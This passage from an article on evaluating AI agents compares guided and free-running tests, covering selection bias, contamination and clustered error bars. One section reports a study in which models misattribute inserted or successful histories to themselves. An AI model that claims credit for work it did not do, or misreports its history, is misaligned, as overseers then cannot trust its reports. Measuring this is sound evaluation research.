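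That makes the models comparable on those tasks, but it still leaves out the dropped tasks, which have no correct steps to supply. A second teacher can solve some of them, and a person may solve the rest. If a few remain unsolved, the tester can report each model's free-running success on them. If a model's success rate falls much more than its rivals' between the retained tasks and the dropped ones, the selection has favored that model.

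### Reference paths that models saw in training

Public recordings may end up in a model's training data, and developers sometimes deliberately train on part of the same collection. The model can then learn the annotators' habits, as Flan-T5-XL probably did on Mind2Web. *GUI-Libra* gives an example in which favoring the recorded action earns the less accurate agent a higher score. At one step, the first agent takes the recorded action 20% of the time and another valid action 70% of the time, so it scores 0.2 but acts correctly 90% of the time. The second agent takes the recorded action 40% of the time and the other valid action 10% of the time, so it scores 0.4 but acts correctly only 50% of the time.

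Steps with several equally good choices can reveal whether an agent has already seen the recordings. An agent that fills in a three-field form in random order should match the recording at about 61% of steps. A score of 95% suggests that it knows the recorded order, though people and models may both just fill in forms from top to bottom. Newly recorded forms help distinguish these explanations. If the agent matches old recordings much more often than new ones of the same kind, and other agents don't, it has probably seen the old ones.

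Generated tasks avoid much of the difficulty because a tester can create new cases for each comparison, although the model may still have been trained on the same kind of puzzle. Yang and colleagues calculate that their rules allow 32,768 different number games, about 1.2 million graphs for depth-first search and about 9 × 10^16 for breadth-first search.

### Models that recognise a foreign history

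In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell that someone else wrote the earlier replies attributed to them. In one experiment, they inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preference, for example between independent and blockbuster games, and then asked the model whether any of its earlier text came from outside. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where the text was, and never said that its own text came from outside.

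Models recognized replaced replies much less often when nobody asked about them. When models only had to continue an edited conversation, they almost never objected to the replaced replies, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Models may be even less likely to question correct steps, because some, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a successful coding history as their own than a failed one.

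A model can also depart from a history it didn't write without recognising that the history isn't its own. In the preference experiments, Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual answer while still claiming the inserted text as its own. Whether it went back depended mostly on whether it disagreed with the content, while recognition depended more on style. In a guided test, a model that would have chosen a different plan might return to that plan and score lower. But choosing between kinds of game is very different from choosing the next step in a repair, and these experiments don't show that recognition changes guided accuracy.

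Careless formatting is the best documented of the practical risks that Wang and colleagues describe. Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations, had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed how often models said they hadn't written the text. Testers should check the exact text that each model receives. They can also easily ask each model afterwards whether the earlier steps were its own, as long as they include some histories that were, for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 said that most of its own successful coding histories weren't its own, so its answers would mean little without that comparison.

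### Steps in the same task are not independent

A guided test scores many steps per task, which makes its results look more precise than they are. Some tasks are harder than others, so a model that gets one step of a task wrong is more likely to get another step of it wrong too, even though the tester asks for each separately. If each task has *m* steps and the correlation between two steps of the same task is *ρ*, then

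effective number of steps = total number of steps / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between steps in the same task is 0.2, 400 tasks of ten steps give about as much precision as 4,000 / 2.8, or about 1,430, independent steps. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 if all 4,000 steps are treated as independent. Adding tasks is better than adding steps to each task. With the same correlation, 800 tasks of five steps also contain 4,000 steps but are equivalent to about 2,220 independent ones.

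Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for this situation. These errors use the correlations in the data, so the tester doesn't have to guess *ρ*. On three question sets that he analysed with Anthropic's models, the clustered errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large as the simple ones. The largest ratio came from DROP, which has many questions about each passage. Its 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as a thousand independent ones.

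Error bars have often remained too narrow since then. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. That would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, is meant to make the proper calculations routine, using methods that are all decades old.

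### Identical prompts in different tasks

Clustering by task doesn't help when different tasks produce the same prompt. In number guessing from a fixed range, the first prompt is the same in every case. The teacher's history can take only two forms at the second step, four at the third, and so on. The first five steps of 400 cases contain about 2,000 scored decisions but at most 31 different prompts (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

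Yang and colleagues turned off random sampling for Gemini-Pro and the open models, so those models should always give the same answer to the same prompt. Their first-step accuracy can then only be 0% or 100%, and 400 cases provide no more information about it than one. The solution is to score each distinct prompt once, or to vary the range so that the prompts differ.

When a model's answers to the same prompt vary, sampling several of them gives a better estimate of its accuracy at that step, but it doesn't replace adding new tasks. Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A second answer to each question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and further answers can't bring the total reduction above two thirds.

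Miller also advises against reducing the randomness in sampling to get steadier scores. A model that is right 60% of the time at some step would then be right every time, and one that is right 40% of the time would always be wrong. Yang and colleagues couldn't turn off sampling for the GPT models, so their table compares models under different settings.

### Comparing two models on the same steps

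Guided tests have one statistical advantage, because all models can face the same decisions. The tester can then compare two models step by step instead of comparing their averages. Steps that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not count in this comparison.

Suppose models A and B are tested on the same 4,000 steps. Both are wrong at 170 steps, only B is wrong at another 60, and only A is wrong at another 30. A scores 95.0% and B scores 94.25%.

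| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate averages | 0.50 points | 1.5 |
| Step by step | 0.24 points | 3.2 |
| Step by step, clustered by task | 0.40 points | 1.9 |

The second row would count as strong evidence for A, but it ignores the clustering. The third row uses an assumed correlation of 0.2 between differences within a task, and its result falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With real data, the tester would calculate the clustered error from the differences, and that error could be smaller if both models do poorly on the same tasks.

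In free-running tests, the models soon reach different states, so the tester can pair their results on each task but not their individual steps.

The threshold also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two of those pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level.

### How many steps does a comparison need?

Near-perfect models need very large tests. The number of independent steps per model is roughly

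*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*e*_1(1 − *e*_1) + *e*_2(1 − *e*_2)) / (*e*_1 − *e*_2)²

where *e*_1 and *e*_2 are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To tell an error rate of 0.1% from 0.2%, a tester needs about 23,500 independent steps for each model. If the steps come from ten-step tasks with a correlation of 0.2, that means about 65,800 steps, or 6,580 tasks.

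Pairing may not reduce this by much. It helps when both models fail at the same steps, but rare errors can occur at almost random steps, as they seemed to when Meyerson and colleagues ran the same model twice.

Comparing the models on long free-running tasks also takes many steps. If neither model can repair a mistake, one would complete 61% of 500-step tasks and the other 37%, and 65 attempts per model would be enough to tell them apart. Those attempts would take more than 20,000 steps per model, even if each ended at its first mistake.

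The uncertainty also affects any estimate of how long a task the model can complete. With ten errors in 10,000 independent steps, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.1%, which gives a 50% horizon of 693 steps. But the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the horizon could be anywhere from about 380 to 1,440 steps. If one model made ten errors and another made fifteen, their best estimates would be 693 and 462 steps, but the results wouldn't be enough to show that the models differ.

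For more ordinary scores, Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 independent questions. In his example, a tester who wants to detect a difference of 3 points between two models needs 969. (He takes the variance of the difference to be 1/9. The assumptions he states actually give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727.)

### A sound comparison

A tester who wants to know which of several models is better can combine guided and free-running tests as follows:

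1. Fix the set of tasks before any teacher or model attempts them, and keep tasks that one teacher fails if another can supply the steps.
2. Choose at least two teachers that work differently, for example a recorded person and a model from outside the families under test.
3. Have every model answer at every state on both teachers' paths. Within each teacher, all models should see the same history, in the same plain format.
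4. Let every model attempt the same tasks alone, with the same limit on steps.
5. Test one model twice and compare the two sets of results as if they came from different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a check of this kind. If the test often finds a difference here, the intervals are too narrow.
6. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole tasks. For 400 tasks, draw 400 at random with replacement, keep all the steps and all the models' answers for each, and recalculate every difference between models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values gives the interval.

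The two teachers will usually go through different states and write different histories. Any points where their paths meet, such as the payment page for the same flight with the same bag, are especially useful because the decision is the same and only the history differs.

The following results are invented, with intervals about as wide as those from 400 ten-step tasks. The second teacher comes from model A's family to illustrate a poor choice of teacher.

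| Score | Model A | Model B | A minus B, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, recorded person | 93% | 94% | −1 point (−2.3 to +0.3) |
| Guided, model from A's family | 96% | 93% | +3 points (+1.7 to +4.3) |
| Task success, alone | 48% | 61% | −13 points (−19 to −7) |

A tester who had used only the second teacher would have concluded that A was better. With the person as teacher, the scores are too close to show which model is better. The two comparisons differ by 4 points (interval roughly 2 to 6), so the choice of teacher clearly matters. Averaging each model's two guided scores would put A ahead by a point, but that average depends entirely on which two teachers the tester picked.

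B is clearly better at finishing tasks. Since the models perform about equally when given a person's correct earlier steps, B's advantage probably comes from something the guided test handles for both models, such as recovering from mistakes or stopping at the right time. The tester can look for the cause by reading attempts where B succeeded and A failed, starting from A's first mistake. If A tends to repeat mistakes that B goes back and fixes, B's advantage likely comes from better recovery. Restarting both models from the states A reached after its mistakes would test this directly.
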